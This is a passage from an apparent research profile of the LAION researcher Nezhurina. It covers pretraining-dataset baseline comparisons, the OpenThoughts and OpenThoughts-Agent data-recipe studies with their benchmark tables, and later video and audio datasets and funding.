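| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 10.2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| DCLM-baseline | 1 trillion | 10.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 10.2 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 3.06 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 3.06 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
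| Comma-0.1 | 300 billion | 3.06 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CommonCorpus-en | 300 billion | 3.06 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 trillion | 112 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4 trillion | 40.8 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Nemotron-CC-HQ, a mix of web and synthetic text, was the strongest dataset. The model trained on it matched SmolLM2-1.7B with about one-eleventh of the compute. This holds only for the 11 tests, most of which measure English understanding. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, SmolLM2 scored 0.31 on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K and 0.35 on the programming benchmark MBPP, while a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 0.03 and 0.04.

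The size of Nemotron's lead is also uncertain. In version 0.01, the model trained on 1 trillion tokens of DCLM-baseline averaged 0.57, against 0.66 for Nemotron. In version 0.02, a model trained on the same dataset and number of tokens averaged 0.64, with most of the gain on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The order didn't change, but the gap shrank from 0.09 to 0.03, and Nezhurina and colleagues don't explain why.

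#### EuroLLM and misleading trends

EuroLLM-1.7B used about 13 times as much compute as the FineWeb-Edu model trained on 300 billion tokens and still scored lower. When a trend is drawn from only two model sizes, a weak small model can make a training method appear to scale well. If two model families both reach 0.70 at a large size, but one starts at 0.60 and the other at 0.52, the second has the steeper trend only because its small model is weak. Comparing both families with a shared baseline can reveal the weak starting point.

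The 2025 release took EuroLLM's low scores as evidence that mixing languages in training can badly damage performance. Version 0.02 drops that conclusion because EuroLLM differs from the baselines in many other ways. The Nemotron model also did better than EuroLLM on translated MMLU questions in several languages, though its supposedly English training data may contain some text in those languages.

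#### MixtureVitae

MixtureVitae is a dataset of 211 billion tokens. It combines openly licensed and public-domain text with sources that its makers consider low-risk, such as government websites, and a large amount of synthetic instruction, maths and reasoning data. It ranked near the bottom when used to train the smallest models, but at 1.7 billion parameters it scored within 0.01 of FineWeb-Edu. Researchers who tested only small models would therefore have rejected it.

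Nearly all of that catching up comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that MixtureVitae beat FineWeb-Edu on an average of ten tests that excluded CommonsenseQA. In the version 0.02 scores, FineWeb-Edu leads on those ten too, by about 0.60 to 0.57.

MixtureVitae's advantage in maths is much larger. The model trained on it scored 0.53 on GSM8K, while models trained on the other datasets in the comparison scored 0.06 or less. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens, removing the instruction and maths data cut the score from 0.47 to 0.03. The dataset includes GSM8K's own training questions, so some of the gain may come from practice on very similar problems. The AIW problem had also already shown that a high GSM8K score guarantees little about a model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues checked for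 leaked test questions, and the scores stayed high after they removed the overlapping ones.

Licensing alone can't explain the low scores of CommonCorpus-en and Comma-0.1, because MixtureVitae scored much higher. But MixtureVitae differs from them in its sources and its synthetic and instruction data, so the comparison doesn't show how good a dataset of openly licensed human writing could be.

#### What the baselines can't settle

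Some of the 11 tests barely distinguish the datasets. Each MMLU question has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25, and most of the 1.7-billion-parameter models were still close to that after training on 300 billion tokens. The exceptions were the models trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae, which both contain many texts written as instructions or questions. A higher MMLU score at this size may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

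The team tuned the shared recipe on FineWeb-Edu and C4, an older web dataset, and didn't retune it for the others. This keeps the comparison simple, but another dataset might do better with different settings. So Nezhurina and colleagues describe their results as the effect of changing the dataset under one particular procedure, not as a measure of the best each dataset can do.

The largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the team measured too few combinations of size and data to fit full scaling laws. MixtureVitae's rise through the ranking suggests that the order at 1.7 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models.

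## Training data for reasoning and agents, 2025 to 2026

The open-sci-ref baselines compare datasets for pretraining. Nezhurina has also worked on data for fine-tuning, where a small dataset can have a large effect, as it did for S1.1-32B on AIW Friends. Developers of the strongest reasoning models rarely publish their fine-tuning examples, so outsiders can't easily tell which kinds work best.

### OpenThoughts

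*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning models. Five of its 50 authors share first authorship. Nezhurina is listed seventh, as one of five "additional core contributors".

Each training example pairs a question about maths, programming or science with a chain of reasoning and an answer generated by an existing reasoning model, called the teacher. For each experiment, the team changed one part of the procedure, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

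Some results went against common practice. Taking programming questions from only the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for a mix of 16 sources. Removing answers that looked wrong brought no clear benefit. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several benchmarks. Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length did help.

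The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, with up to 16 different answers to each question. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The data may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek started from a different version of the underlying Qwen model. The 12 benchmarks don't test consistency across variations of one problem, which was the focus of the AIW study.

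ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, selected the paper for a talk in 2026. A co-author's page for *OpenThoughts* puts it in the top 1.8%.

### OpenThoughts-Agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a computer terminal. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the OpenThoughts approach to agents. Nezhurina shares first authorship with Negin Raoof, Richard Zhuang and Etash Guha.

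Each training example pairs a task with the full record of a teacher model's attempt at it, including the commands it ran and the computer's output. The new model learns to imitate these records. Most earlier open datasets for agents targeted a single benchmark, and the team wanted data that would help on many kinds of task.

They divided the making of such a dataset into six stages and tested the options at each stage separately. Every experiment used 10,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which took about 160 GPU hours. The team then ran the result three times on each task of three benchmarks:

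- 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real bugs in open-source Python software
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 command-line tasks in areas from system administration to biology (Nezhurina is also a co-author of Terminal-Bench)
- OpenThoughts-TBLite, 100 tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench that serve as a quicker substitute for it

A plain average of the three scores would mostly reflect SWE-bench, where the results differed by up to 32 points, compared with about 10 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team therefore converted each score x into a z-score:

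z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average score of all the options at that stage on that benchmark, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A z-score of +1 means one standard deviation better than average. The option with the highest average of its three z-scores won the stage. Questions from Super User, a help forum for computer users, came second of 95 task sources by z-score but would have come seventh by plain average.

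The table shows the winning option at each stage and one of the options it beat. The scores are plain averages over the three benchmarks and are comparable only within a row, because the data changed between stages.

| Stage | Winner | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing task sources | SWE-smith | 18.8% | The lowest-ranked of 95 sources | 2.0% |
| 2. Mixing sources | The four best | 18.2% | The best one alone | 16.7% |
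| 3. Rewriting tasks | No rewriting | 15.6% | Harder versions of the tasks | 12.3% |
| 4. Filtering tasks | Those with the longest GPT-5 responses | 17.4% | A random selection | 14.1% |
| 5. Choosing a teacher | GLM-4.7 | 18.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9% |
| 6. Filtering the records | At least five turns | 19.9% | Removing records from sub-agents | 17.1% |

The choice of task source mattered most. The gap between the best and worst of the 95 candidates was many times the random error, more than the spread expected from testing so many. Different sources also improved different skills. SWE-smith, a set of artificial bug-fixing tasks, gave the highest SWE-bench score, while Super User gave the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The winning mix combined these two with the team's own artificial bug reports and a question forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos. Mixing four sources worked only slightly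 better than mixing two.

None of the six ways of rewriting the tasks reliably did better than leaving them unchanged. Making the tasks harder lowered the SWE-bench score from 20.7% to 10.7%.

Keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses worked better than a random selection. Raoof and colleagues treat response length as a sign of difficulty, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat a random selection, by 1.9 points.

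The strongest model was again not the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks among the candidate teachers, but the model that learned from it did worst. The best teacher is less certain because two Chinese models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, were nearly tied. GLM-4.7 ranked first by z-score, while Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher plain average.

In the last stage, the team kept only records with at least five turns, or exchanges between the model and the computer. The z-scores overstate this filter's lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three filters scored between 10.5% and 11.6%, a gap smaller than the standard error of the winner's score, yet the winner's z-score was about +1.3. Because longer records contain more tokens, the team also compared them with a random selection of records at the same total of about 145 million tokens, which gives better evidence. Training on the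 longer records still gave a higher average score, 18.0% against 14.5%.

#### From 10,000 to 100,000 examples

The team then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, on larger datasets. They first collected more attempts at the same tasks, but scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. Adding sources did not reliably help either, since a mix of 16 did worse than a mix of four on all three benchmarks.

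Rewriting the tasks worked, though it had not helped at 10,000 examples. The Tezos forum had supplied only 997 different tasks. Rewriting turned them into more than 21,000 versions, and the scores kept rising up to 100,000 examples. Rewriting probably didn't help at 10,000 because a dataset that small doesn't repeat its tasks often enough for the lack of variety to matter. The new dataset also included more attempts at tasks that drew long responses from a small GPT-5 model, which may account for some of the gain.

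The finished model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks. The strongest earlier open-data model in the comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. The team did not use the last five benchmarks in the table in the experiments that shaped the dataset.

| Benchmark | OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | Qwen3-32B, the starting model |
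|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.0% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26.2% | 25.1% | 7.5% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 32.4% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| BFCL-Parity (calling software tools) | 85.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 47.8% | 62.6% | 6.8% |
| GAIA-127 (general assistance) | 23.6% | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (financial research) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
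| **Average** | **44.8%** | **40.9%** | **22.8%** |

The lead is uneven. OpenThinkerAgent lost clearly on MedAgentBench, and its advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA-127 was only about one point.

One of OpenThinkerAgent's largest gains was on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already judged in February 2026 to have lost its value as a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Without that benchmark, OpenThinkerAgent's average lead falls from 3.9 to 2.5 points. SWE-bench results also partly determined how datasets ranked at each stage, so the benchmark's faults could have influenced the choice of training data.

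Raoof and colleagues claim the best average only among open-data models of up to 32 billion parameters that start from Qwen3 or an older Qwen family. The newer Qwen3.5 was already available, but they stayed with Qwen3 to keep all their experiments comparable. The dataset might help a newer model less, particularly if its makers had already trained it on similar tasks.

#### Reinforcement learning

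In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The team tried this only with the 8-billion-parameter model. A task source's rank for fine-tuning was a poor guide to its rank for reinforcement learning. The best of the eight sources tested was pymethods2test, a collection of short programming problems that had ranked 85th of 95 for fine-tuning. SWE-smith, the best source for fine-tuning, came sixth, perhaps because the starting model had already learned from it.

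The best model from this experiment averaged 27.9% on the seven benchmarks after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and then reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. Fine-tuning alone on 100,000 examples gave 27.4%. Without fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning barely improved the original Qwen3-8B.

### Video and audio datasets in late 2026

In her later 2026 papers, Nezhurina returned to images and sound. In August, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) released *LAION-BVD*, a dataset of 1.3 billion links to online videos, with model-written captions for 55 million clips. They downloaded 80 million of the videos, totaling 13.5 million hours. LAION permits only research use of the dataset.

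The team trained a video model on 10 million of the clips and another on the same number from InternVid, an earlier dataset. The model trained on the new clips averaged 61.3% on classification and search tests, compared with 58.0% for the InternVid model. When the team blended each trained model with its starting version, a common way to improve results, the lead shrank to 2.1 points. They tried several blends for their own model but only one for the InternVid model, so a fair comparison may show an even smaller lead.

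The team added no safety filter when collecting the links and relied on moderation by YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. This was a risky choice given the abuse material found through LAION-5B's links, although that dataset drew on the open web, which has no such moderation.

In November, *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) described the audio dataset behind the CLAP2 models. Nezhurina was the fourth of seven authors. The team started from 1.48 billion audio samples, removed duplicates and silence, reduced the share of common content, and kept 365 million clips of up to 30 seconds. The largest CLAP2 model averaged 53.6% on MAEB, a benchmark with 30 audio tasks, compared with 35.2% for the original CLAP. Nearly all of the improvement came from speech, where the score rose from 26.4% to 54.6%, and music, where it rose from 68.4% to 76.2%. On the six tasks with other sounds,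 the score fell from 28.3% to 27.9%.

### Present position and funding

LAION's team page lists Nezhurina as a doctoral student whose research interests are open multimodal foundation models (which handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound), datasets, scaling laws, large-scale reinforcement learning, and the training and evaluation of agents.

In the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, Nezhurina and Jitsev acknowledge European Union funding through the ELLIOT, OpenEuroLLM, LLMs4EU and MINERVA projects. They also thank the German Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space for grants under OPENHAFM, WestAI and MINERVA. The computing time came from Jülich's machines and from supercomputers in Italy and Spain.

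LAION's synthetic-data project with EuroHPC JU builds directly on OpenThoughts, OpenThoughts-Agent and MixtureVitae. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* names Robin Rombach of the company Black Forest Labs as principal investigator and doesn't mention Nezhurina. The project has computing time on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, for a year from March 2026. It aims to generate about 100 million examples of reasoning, 100 million records of agents at work, and captions for 300 million images, sounds and videos.

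The planned dataset for agents is a thousand times the size of the largest one in the OpenThoughts-Agent paper. Raoof and colleagues had written that they had not tested whether their results would hold for millions of examples.
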